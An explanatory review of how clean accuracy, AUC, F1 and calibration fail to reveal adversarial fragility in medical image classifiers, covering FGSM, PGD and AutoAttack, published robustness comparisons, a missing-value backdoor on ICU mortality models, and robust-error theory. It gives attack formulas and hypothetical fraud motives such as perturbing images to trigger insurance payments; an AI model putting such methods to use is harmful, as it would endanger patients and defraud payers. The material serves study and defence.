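# Clean accuracy, AUC and F1 versus adversarial robustness in diagnostic classifiers, and the metrics that reveal collapse

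## The classifier, its metrics and the attacks

A diagnostic classifier is a program that uses patient data, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, to estimate whether the patient has a particular disease. Most current ones are neural networks trained on large sets of labelled images. Researchers evaluate them on a test set of patients who were not in the training data, and report accuracy, recall, precision, F1 and AUC. These figures measure performance on unaltered images. An adversarial attack adds a small calculated change to each image, often too faint for a person to notice, to make the classifier give the wrong answer. A classifier with excellent published figures can misclassify almost every altered image.

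*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) traces adversarial attacks back at least to spam filters, which spammers got past by misspelling words or adding harmless ones. The paper was an early demonstration of such attacks in medicine, against classifiers for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and melanoma.

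### One classifier and its clean numbers

This example uses an invented classifier and an invented test set of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease (a prevalence of 0.2). The classifier gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, which doctors read as the predicted risk of disease. It classifies a patient as positive when the score is at least 0.2, the operating threshold. A threshold this low makes sense when missing a case of the disease does much more harm than an unnecessary follow-up.

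| | Called positive (score ≥ 0.2) | Called negative (score < 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 180 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 200 |
| Healthy | 40 false positives (FP) | 760 true negatives (TN) | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Five of the usual metrics follow from these four counts.

| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all patients classified correctly | (TP + TN) / all = 940/1,000 | 0.94 |
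| Recall (sensitivity) | share of diseased patients called positive | TP / (TP + FN) = 180/200 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | share of healthy patients called negative | TN / (TN + FP) = 760/800 | 0.95 |
| Precision | share of positive calls that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) = 180/220 | 0.82 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 360/420 | 0.86 |

Accuracy has to be interpreted alongside prevalence, because a program that labeled every patient healthy would score 0.80 on this test set. Recall and specificity each use only one row of the first table, so they don't depend on the mix of sick and healthy patients. Their average, called balanced accuracy, is 0.925 here. Precision uses both rows and depends heavily on the mix. With the same recall and specificity but only 20 diseased patients in 1,000, there would be 18 true positives and 49 false positives, and precision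 would drop to 0.27.

F1 excludes true negatives. Adding 10,000 obviously healthy patients whom the classifier correctly labels negative raises accuracy above 0.99 but leaves F1 at 0.86.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, does not depend on the threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of healthy patients called positive as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. AUC therefore measures ranking, and the four counts only give a range for it. Of the 160,000 possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, 136,800 have the diseased patient above the threshold and the healthy one below, so they are certainly in the right order. Another 800 are certainly in the wrong order. The AUC must lie between 0.855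 and 0.995, depending on the individual scores.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 30% of patients with scores near 0.3 have the disease. In the running example, good calibration would mean an average score of about 0.82 among the 220 patients called positive, of whom 180 have the disease, and about 0.03 among the 780 called negative. A classifier can rank patients perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every score of a well-calibrated classifier leaves the order of the patients and the AUC unchanged, but the scores no longer match the risks.

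### Perturbations and budgets

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give the standard definition. Write *x* for the original image, *y* for its true label and *f* for the classifier. An adversarial example is an altered image $\hat{x} = x + \delta$ such that

$$f(\hat{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, \hat{x}) \leq \varepsilon.$$

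Here δ is the perturbation, *d* is a measure of distance between images, and ε is the perturbation budget. The most common measure is the largest change to any single pixel, called the ℓ∞ or max norm. With this measure, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so a budget of 4/255 lets each pixel shift by up to four levels.

The budget is a rough stand-in for "too small to matter to a human reader". In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose the max norm for their experiments but noted that better measures of perceived similarity remained to be worked out. A robustness claim means little unless it is reported with the distance measure and ε used.

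Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a change as small as four brightness levels per pixel can matter because the changes add up. Consider a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the more harmful direction given its weight, the sum moves by *εmn*, where *n* is the number of pixels and *m* is the average size of a weight. For a fixed ε, the total effect therefore grows with the size of the image.

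As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier computes the log-odds of disease as a weighted sum of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 greyscale image, and every weight has size 0.005. A diseased patient with a score of 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2. With a budget of 4/255 per pixel, an attacker can lower the log-odds by about 3.9, to −1.7, which corresponds to a score of 0.15. This is below the threshold of 0.2, so the classifier misses the disease.

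Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 4/255 with equal probability, the shifts mostly cancel and the log-odds typically change by about 0.02. A classifier can therefore tolerate a noisy scanner and still fail under attack.

### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

An attack needs a quantity to push on, and the usual choice is the loss, the same measure of error that the network learned to make small in training. For a binary classifier with score *s*, where *y* is 1 for disease and 0 for health, the cross-entropy loss is

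$$L = -y \log s - (1 - y)\log(1 - s).$$

The loss is −log *s* for a diseased patient, which grows as the score *s* falls, and −log(1 − *s*) for a healthy patient, which grows as the score rises. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step:

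$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. For logistic regression, no other perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The error rate rose to 99% with ε = 0.25, a plainly visible change equal to a quarter of the brightness range.

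A deep network is not linear, and the gradient at the original image is only a good guide close to it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size, *S* is the set of allowed perturbations, and Π is the projection, which puts any image that has strayed outside the budget back at the nearest allowed one. For the max norm that just means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. (The steps go up the loss. The word "descent" survives because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

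PGD can get stuck on a local peak, so attackers often run it several times from random starting points inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better.

That held up fairly well for their own networks but not for others, and AutoAttack was developed in response. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weak points in ordinary PGD. One is the step size, which the user has to choose and can choose badly. The other is the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident in its answer, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The attack then has no direction to move in, and the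 network looks robust.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and leaves nothing to tune:

- A version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that sets its own step size, starting at 2ε and halving it when progress stalls.
- The same algorithm on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which does not change when the network's raw outputs are all scaled up or down.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
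- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks makes the classifier mislabel it. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published models, all designed to resist attack, and found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported in all but one case. For 13 models, the gap was more than 10 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small everyday photographs, accuracy under attack fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% for the network from Mądry and colleagues, and from 66.9% to 26.93% for another network.

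The version of the DLR loss in AutoAttack uses the network's third- and fourth-largest outputs, but a disease-or-no-disease classifier has at most two outputs. Anyone testing a binary model has to drop the component that uses this loss or replace the loss, so an AutoAttack evaluation of a binary model can be less thorough than one of a ten-class photograph classifier.

### What the attacker knows

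Computing the gradient in these formulas requires the network's weights. An attacker who has them is called a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker, who lacks them, has two main options. One is to submit altered images and observe how the scores change, as Square Attack does. The other is to train a substitute network and attack that, since images that fool the substitute often fool the target too.

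In a 2018 experiment, Finlayson and colleagues compared white-box attacks with black-box attacks built on a substitute network. They ran 20 iterations of PGD with ε = 0.02. The substitute had the same architecture as the target but was trained independently.

| Accuracy | Retinopathy | Pneumothorax | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Black-box PGD | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
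| White-box PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

When the attacker didn't have the weights, the melanoma classifier held up somewhat better, but the retinopathy classifier did no better. Knowing the architecture gives the attacker a real advantage, though it may be realistic to assume an attacker would know it. According to the paper, most successful medical image classifiers of the time were fine-tuned versions of a few public networks, and the pressure to publish and validate them makes their designs easy to find out.

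The white-box result still largely holds in recent work. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 on networks trained with standard methods on five medical image datasets, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so the result may not hold for full-resolution scans.

### What the attacker wants

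With only two classes, each patient can be misclassified in only one way. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) defines the target label as 1 − *y*, so the attack changes disease present to disease absent, or the reverse. These two errors are very different in a clinic and should have separate names.

A missed-disease attack perturbs only diseased patients' images, to lower their scores. In the running example it can target 180 patients, since the classifier already misses the other 20. A false-alarm attack perturbs only healthy patients' images, to raise their scores, and can target 760. Experiments commonly run both attacks at once, as in the 2018 experiment, where the goal was a wrong answer on every image. This is a sensible stress test but an unlikely goal for a real attacker, because people with a reason to tamper mostly want errors in one direction.

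The best-known account of those reasons is *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*. Its main setting is American health insurance, where providers want to maximise payments and insurers want to minimise them. If an insurer pays for mole removal only when a melanoma classifier confirms the need, a dishonest dermatologist has a motive to cause false alarms. Sending in an image of someone else's melanoma fails if the insurer checks that the image belongs to the patient, but a perturbed image of the patient's own mole would pass that check. Doctors often disagree about borderline moles, so a later human review might not catch the fraud.

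Insurers can also have the opposite incentive. In their 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues imagine a rule that requires insurers to cover eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms retinopathy. An insurer could then cut its bills with a missed-disease attack, perturbing mildly positive images so that the classifier labels them negative.

Some motives for these attacks are harder to condemn. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe a physician who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller and words the record so that an insurer's risk model will allow the prescription. They also describe a company that adds adversarial noise to a drug trial's post-treatment images, perhaps for money or to rescue a borderline result for a drug it believes in.

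All of these cases were hypothetical. The *Science* article said in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, although cruder gaming, such as billing for a costlier service than the one performed, was rampant. A later paper on chatbots rather than image classifiers, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, again names drug companies and health care providers as possible attackers.

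A hospital deciding whether to buy the classifier in the running example would probably see only its accuracy of 0.94, recall of 0.90, F1 of 0.86 and perhaps its AUC. These metrics are all calculated from one score per patient, on the image as it was taken. An attacker can choose any other image within ε of that one. What can the hospital infer from the clean metrics about the classifier's performance under attack?

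## Experiments in which similar clean scores hid different robustness

Published experiments suggest that a hospital can infer very little about a classifier's robustness from its clean score. Two classifiers can perform equally well on a clean test set and still react very differently to an attack. For example, *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compared two networks for kidney cancer with clean AUCs of 0.960 and 0.958. Under the strongest of the paper's three PGD settings, the first network's AUC fell to 0.429 and the second's to 0.827.

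### Kidney and stomach cancer

Both networks classified kidney tumours by subtype (clear cell, chromophobe or papillary) from microscope slides of stained tissue. The one that collapsed was a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. The other was a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into small squares and learns how they relate to each other. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained both on 897 patients from a public archive and tested them on 249 patients from Aachen. A slide is too large to process at once, so they cut each one into tiles, chose 100 at random and averaged the predictions. They ran every experiment five times with different random seeds and reported the mean.

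A second task was to sort stomach cancers into two subtypes, intestinal and diffuse. The ResNet had a clean AUC of 0.782 and the ViT had 0.768. The table gives the main results, including those for networks that had adversarial training (training on attacked images with the correct labels).

| Network and task | Clean AUC | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, kidney | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
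| ViT, kidney | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ResNet, kidney, adversarial training | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| ViT, kidney, adversarial training | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
| ResNet, stomach | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| ResNet, stomach, adversarial training | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |
| ViT, stomach, adversarial training | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.657 |

On kidney cancer, the difference between the two ordinary networks was small at the lowest budget (p = 0.06) and clear at the other two. On stomach cancer, the ResNet's AUC fell to 0.000, so nearly every patient got a higher score for the wrong subtype than for the right one. The ordinary ViT was significantly more robust at all three budgets.

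The largest of these budgets, ε = 0.0015, is only about a tenth of the 4/255 in the earlier examples. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does, that is less than half of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Saving the attacked image as an 8-bit file would round the change away, so an attacker would have to alter the image after the diagnostic software had loaded it. The change would also be too small to see. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues showed attacked tiles to one doctor and estimated that the noise became visible at an ε of about 0.19 for the ResNet and 0.13 for the ViT.

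These AUCs are calculated slightly differently from the AUC in the running example, which has one disease and one score per patient. With three subtypes, each patient has three scores. Micro-averaging pools them all, giving 249 scores for correct subtypes and 498 for wrong ones, and the AUC is the probability that a random score from the first group is higher than a random score from the second. A common subtype can dominate this figure. If 70% of patients had clear cell cancer, 20% papillary and 10% chromophobe, a program that gave every patient the scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 without looking at the slide would have a micro-averaged AUC of 0.80. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues balanced the classes in training, so their networks were unlikely to do this. But the pooled AUC still doesn't show which subtype the attacks affected most.

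Adversarial training lowered the ResNet's clean AUC on kidney cancer by 0.006 but raised its AUC under the strongest attack from 0.429 to 0.932. A hospital that chose between these two ResNets by clean AUC would buy the one without adversarial training, which collapses under attack. After adversarial training, the ResNet also outperformed the ViT on kidney cancer at every attack budget, reversing the order of the architectures.

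However, the adversarial training used the same attack, at the same strength, as the hardest test. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tried AdvDrop, an attack that removes fine detail instead of adding noise. It changed the ResNet's prediction on 56–69% of tiles before adversarial training and 69–76% after.

The ViT's advantage also depends on the perturbation budget, ε. In this comparison of 450 tiles, an attack succeeded if it changed the predicted subtype. At ε = 0.0015, PGD succeeded on 50.2% of tiles with the ordinary ResNet and 14.4% with the ordinary ViT. At ε = 0.1, the rates were 64.0% and 60.9%. AutoAttack at that budget succeeded slightly more often against the ViT (55.8%) than against the ResNet (54.9%).

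At ε = 0.1, Square Attack alone had exactly the same success rate as the full AutoAttack on each network. This would happen if both attacks made the network misclassify every tile it had originally classified correctly, which would leave neither network with any robust accuracy. The paper gives this setting little weight on the grounds that ε = 0.1 is at the threshold of human perception, but its own estimates of that threshold are higher for both networks. The abstract's claim that ViTs are "orders of magnitude more robust" is too strong, because no attack succeeded even ten times as often on the ordinary ResNet as on the ordinary ViT.

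### Shallower and deeper ResNets

Clean accuracy can also be misleading within a single family of networks. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (2022) compares ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on chest X-rays, dermoscopy images (magnified photographs of skin) and OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina). Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD, in percent. The attack budgets are presumably in brightness levels out of 255. They differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

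| Images | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, ε = 10 | 94.01 / 82.14 | 88.27 / 74.05 | 84.92 / 72.96 | 89.90 / 61.11 |
| Dermoscopy, ε = 1 | 88.14 / 82.37 | 89.56 / 74.49 | 88.02 / 80.01 | 89.64 / 74.92 |
| OCT, ε = 4 | 78.12 / 47.28 | 71.01 / 62.56 | 62.77 / 57.06 | 88.67 / 67.95 |

On chest X-rays, ResNet-50 had the second-best clean accuracy but the worst accuracy under attack. On dermoscopy images, all four networks scored within 1.7 points of each other before the attack, and the two with the highest scores had the two lowest scores after it.

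These results don't show that high clean accuracy causes fragility. ResNet-8 was the most accurate network on chest X-rays both before and after the attack, and ResNet-50 was on OCT scans, so choosing the network with the highest clean accuracy would have selected the most robust one in both cases. But ResNet-8, which had the second-highest clean accuracy on OCT scans, lost 31 points under attack and finished last.

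### Pathology foundation models

Many newer pathology systems start from a foundation model, a large network already trained to turn tissue images into lists of numbers that describe them. A developer can then train a small classifier on those numbers, which is called a linear probe if the classifier is linear. In *THUNDER*, Marza, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) tested 23 foundation models this way on 12 classification datasets. They measured F1 on clean images and how many points it lost under a five-step PGD attack.

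The rankings by clean F1 and by loss agree only loosely. This table shows six of the models, with F1 as a percentage averaged over the 12 datasets. Rank 1 is the highest clean F1 or the smallest loss.

| Model | Clean F1 (rank) | Points lost at ε = 0.0015 (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 83.9 (1) | 34.3 (2) |
| H-optimus-1 | 83.3 (2) | 58.0 (17) |
| Midnight | 82.9 (3) | 36.3 (4) |
| Virchow2 | 82.7 (4) | 33.6 (1) |
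| TITAN's image encoder | 80.8 (9) | 75.3 (23) |
| Phikon | 78.4 (13) | 34.4 (3) |

H-optimus-1 and Midnight come closest here to a controlled comparison. They share an architecture, a general training method and a size of 1.1 billion parameters, but H-optimus-1 was trained on a million slides and Midnight on 12,000. Their clean F1 scores differ by 0.4 points, while their losses under attack differ by almost 22 points. On Camelyon17-WILDS, a breast cancer dataset with only two classes, H-optimus-1 lost 76.7 points and Midnight lost 23.0.

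Across the 17 models trained on pathology images, the rank correlation between clean F1 and robustness is about 0.4, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. Part of the mismatch arises because robustness is measured here by how much F1 a model loses under attack, and a model with a higher clean score can lose more. Ranking the models by the F1 that remains after the attack raises the correlation to about 0.6. Clean F1 therefore says something about robustness in this group, but not enough to choose a model by. For example, H-optimus-1 ranks second of the 17 on clean images but about eleventh on remaining F1.

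Nearly all of these models are vision transformers, so the kidney cancer result is hard to accept as a general rule about architectures. The ViT in that experiment changed its answer on 14% of tiles at ε = 0.0015. At the same nominal ε, the F1 score of even the most robust model in Marza and colleagues' benchmark fell by a third of the 0-to-1 scale, although the two papers may scale pixel values differently.

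Larger perturbation budgets shrink the differences between models here too. At ε = 0.035, where Marza and colleagues still found the perturbed images indistinguishable by eye, H-optimus-1 lost about 81 points, leaving roughly 2, and Midnight lost about 68, leaving roughly 15.

PGD calculates a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead tested a single noise pattern added unchanged to every image. They produced the pattern using one model, UNI2-h, and applied it to seven foundation models, each with a linear probe trained on clean images to identify nine types of tissue in colorectal samples. The test set had 7,180 images from 50 patients who were not in the training data. The budget was ε = 20, presumably out of 255 brightness levels, which would make it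 at least fifty times the 0.0015 in the table above.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the noise pattern |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 97.37% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% |

Under attack, UNI2-h's accuracy was close to the 11% expected from random guessing among nine tissue types. It was at a disadvantage because the attack pattern was made from its own features. Comparing Virchow2 with Prov-GigaPath is fairer, since the attack used no information about either. Their scores differed by less than one point on clean images but by 23 points under attack. UNI2-h and Virchow2 were the two most robust models in Marza and colleagues' benchmark, so robustness to a tiny perturbation doesn't guarantee robustness to a larger one of a different kind.

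When Wang and colleagues added random noise with the same ε, the accuracy of every model hardly changed, much as with the linear classifier described earlier. The same fixed pattern also worked on convolutional networks and images from other datasets. On the LC25000 dataset, the accuracy of KimiaNet, a convolutional pathology network, fell from 92.75% to 46.89%.

In one defence experiment, they fitted the models with robustness tokens, a small set of additional trained parameters meant to protect against attacks. Prov-GigaPath's clean accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, but its accuracy with the noise pattern fell from 48.7% to 9.96%. For UNI2-h, the defence changed clean accuracy by 0.1 points and raised accuracy under attack by only about two points. Judging the defence by clean accuracy alone would have made it look harmless or slightly helpful.

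These figures are for small image tiles, while a diagnosis usually depends on a whole slide. Wang and colleagues tested SlideChat, a system that answers questions about whole slides, with a noise pattern made for its image encoder. Its accuracy at predicting oestrogen receptor status, which helps determine breast cancer treatment, dropped from 79.3% to 60.6%. Its accuracy across all tasks dropped only from 54.2% to 49.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that combining many tiles doesn't remove the damage. The results support this, but the overall loss is much smaller than the losses on single tiles.

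### Chest X-rays and an attack without a fixed budget

The recent paper *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* compares three convolutional networks under four attacks on a binary task, detecting atelectasis (a partly or fully collapsed lung). Two of the attacks are FGSM and PGD. The third, Carlini–Wagner, searches for a small change that flips the decision, and the fourth, the paper's own method, uses an image generator to redraw the X-ray.

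| Network | Clean AUC | AUC, FGSM | AUC, PGD | AUC, Carlini–Wagner | AUC, image generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.7931 | 0.4986 | 0.4531 | 0.4496 | 0.3885 |
| ResNet | 0.7561 | 0.7327 | 0.7451 | 0.6894 | 0.5646 |
| EfficientNet | 0.6777 | 0.6494 | 0.6625 | 0.5337 | 0.4032 |

DenseNet had the best clean AUC and the worst AUC under every attack. Under PGD, its AUC fell by 0.34, while the ResNet's fell by 0.01. When the same three architectures had to detect many diseases at once, DenseNet again had the best clean AUC, but it also had the best AUC under PGD and the image generator attack.

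The fall from 0.7931 to 0.3885 in the table came from the image generator attack, which has no fixed ε. The attack tries to keep the new X-ray close to the original and, among the versions that fool the classifier, selects the one with the smallest squared pixel difference. The result therefore shows that such images exist, but it doesn't measure robustness within a stated budget and isn't comparable with results at ε = 0.0015 or 4/255.

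Instead of a perturbation budget, the paper relies on measures of visual similarity and a clinician's readings. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the atelectasis task, but for only 73.8% in the task with many diseases. Where the reading changed, the attack may have changed the apparent disease, so the classifier's new answer might not be an error.

The ResNet may also be less resistant to PGD than it appears. PGD normally does more damage than FGSM, but here it did less to both the ResNet and EfficientNet. FGSM altered the images much more visibly, so the two attacks may have had different perturbation budgets. The PGD attack may also have been too weak to find the ResNet's failures. The other two attacks reduced its AUC more than PGD did, to 0.6894 and 0.5646.

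### Health records with a backdoor

In all these experiments, the attacker changes the inputs to a network whose training was not tampered with. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds altered records to the training data so that the trained model gives the answer the attacker wants when an input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. The attacker has a reason to keep the clean metrics high, because a drop might reveal the backdoor.

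In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) tested a backdoor attack on models that predict whether intensive care patients will die in hospital. The models used 17 measurements from each patient's first 48 hours, taken from MIMIC-III, a large public collection of American hospital records. Emergency records have many gaps, and the trigger was a particular pattern of missing values. In one version of the attack, the trigger made the models predict death for patients who survived, and in the other it made them predict survival for patients who died.

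Only 11.5% of the test patients died, so the study used the area under the precision–recall curve instead of AUC. This curve plots precision against recall as the classification threshold changes. A model that guesses at random has an area equal to the share of positive cases, here 0.115.

Poisoning 2% of the training records lowered AUC on clean test records by an average of about 0.01 across four types of model. On records with the trigger, AUC fell by as much as 0.45, and every poisoned model did worse than random guessing. For the simplest model, poisoning 0.4% of the training records was enough for the trigger to produce the attacker's chosen answer 98% of the time.

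Calibration on clean records was not a useful warning sign either. Joe and colleagues plotted calibration curves for poisoned and unpoisoned models, and the largest gap between any pair was 0.04. A hospital would have trouble noticing even that gap because it would have no unpoisoned copy of the model for comparison.

Heavier poisoning lowered the area under the curve on clean records in one case, when Joe and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training records in the missed-death version. Deaths made up 13.5% of the training data, so if the 5% refers to all records, more than a third of the deaths carried the wrong label and the models had too few correct examples to learn from. The extra poisoning did not help the attacker, because the area on triggered records was about the same at 2% and 5%.

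## Why average performance does not bound worst-case performance

Testing more patients makes an estimate of clean accuracy more precise, but it gives no information about accuracy on the altered images an attacker could use. Two kidney cancer networks could therefore have almost the same clean AUC but very different AUCs under attack.

### Clean error, robust error and the difference between them

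The two kinds of error are linked by a simple sum, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues showed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Write *y* = +1 for a diseased patient and −1 for a healthy one, and let *f*(*x*) be the score minus the operating threshold. The classifier is right when *f*(*x*) and *y* have the same sign. Clean error is the probability of a wrong answer on the original image:

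$$R_{\text{clean}} = \Pr\big[f(X)Y \leq 0\big].$$

Robust error is the probability that at least one image within the budget gets a wrong answer:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = \Pr\big[\text{some } X' \text{ with } d(X, X') \leq \varepsilon \text{ has } f(X')Y \leq 0\big].$$

Robust accuracy is one minus this. Now sort the patients by what happens to their original images. If the classifier gets the original wrong, the patient counts towards robust error automatically, because an attacker is free to change nothing. If the classifier gets the original right, the patient counts only if a wrong decision lies within ε. No patient belongs to both groups, so their probabilities add up:

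$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{clean}} + \Pr\big[f(X)Y > 0 \text{ and a wrong decision lies within } \varepsilon\big].$$

Zhang and colleagues call the last term the boundary error. In the running example, the clean error is 0.06, so the robust error could be anywhere from 0.06 to 1, depending on how many of the 940 correctly classified patients the model would misclassify under an allowed perturbation. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, but it can be as low as zero.

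AUC and calibration do not constrain the boundary error, even though they use the scores themselves. Suppose, for example, that every X-ray has a border of 10,000 black pixels, each with a brightness of 0. A "plain" classifier computes the log-odds of disease from the other 40,000 pixels, with weights of size 0.001, and ignores the border. A "border" classifier has the same weights, plus weights of +0.05 on half the border pixels and −0.05 on the other half. The extra weights multiply zeros, so each patient gets the same score from both classifiers. All their clean metrics are therefore identical, on this test set and on any other with black borders.

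With a budget of 4/255 per pixel, an attacker can shift the plain classifier's log-odds by about 0.6. Against the border classifier, the attacker can also brighten the 5,000 border pixels whose weights have the sign needed to push the score in the desired direction, which raises the total shift to about 4.5. A diseased patient's score of 0.9 falls to 0.83 with the plain classifier and to 0.09 with the border classifier. The patient's margin, the smallest change per pixel that would flip the decision, is about 23 brightness levels with the plain classifier and 3 with the border classifier.

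If the 1,000 patients' scores were spread out in a plausible way, the totals might look like this:

| | Plain classifier | Border classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Correctly classified diseased patients within reach | 10 of 180 | 150 of 180 |
| Correctly classified healthy patients within reach | 30 of 760 | 700 of 760 |
| Boundary error | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Robust error | 0.10 | 0.91 |

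Zhang and colleagues give an even more extreme case. They divide a line into stripes of width ε whose points are alternately all positive and all negative. The best possible classifier has a clean error of 0, but its robust error is 1 because every point is within ε of a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that calls everything positive is more robust, with a clean error and a robust error of 0.5.

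### One strong feature and many weak ones

Putting weight on a black border doesn't improve the diagnosis, so nothing in ordinary training favors it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a more worrying case, in which the vulnerable weights do improve the diagnosis.

Each patient in their model is equally likely to be diseased (*y* = +1) or healthy (*y* = −1) and has *d* + 1 features:

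$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

The first feature is strong and, with *p* = 0.95, matches the diagnosis in 95% of patients. Each of the others is a random number that is on average slightly higher in diseased patients than in healthy ones. Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features and η = 0.03. Each one alone gives the right diagnosis 51.2% of the time, but their average gives it 99.9% of the time because the random variation mostly cancels.

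An attacker who may change each feature by 2η, here 0.06, can subtract that amount from every weak feature of a diseased patient and add it for a healthy one. The weak features then have exactly the distribution of the opposite diagnosis, and a classifier that averages them is right for only 0.1% of patients. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right for 95% of patients before and after the attack.

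Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier does much better on this distribution. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The proof only needs two facts about a classifier. Let *u* be the probability that it contradicts both kinds of feature when the strong one and the weak ones point to the same diagnosis. Let *v* be the probability that it follows the strong feature when they point to different diagnoses. (Both are averages over the two possible diagnoses.)

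On clean data, the weak features point to the true diagnosis, and the strong feature agrees with them with probability *p*. The classifier makes an error if it contradicts both when they agree, or follows the strong feature when they disagree. Its clean error is therefore

$$pu + (1-p)v \leq \delta.$$

Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong diagnosis. Following the strong feature against them is now correct with probability *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* everything points the wrong way. The accuracy under this attack is

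$$(1-p)u + pv.$$

The first inequality gives *v* ≤ (δ − *pu*)/(1 − *p*). Substituting this into the second expression gives

$$(1-p)u + pv \leq \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta - \frac{2p-1}{1-p}\,u,$$

and the last term can only lower the total when *p* is at least 0.5. This proves the theorem.

For *p* = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the cap is 0.95 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.19. The features conflict in only 5% of clean patients, and a classifier with 99% accuracy can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those conflicts. Under attack, the features conflict in 95% of patients, and the strong feature is right in all of these conflicts, but the classifier still follows it in at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all patients.

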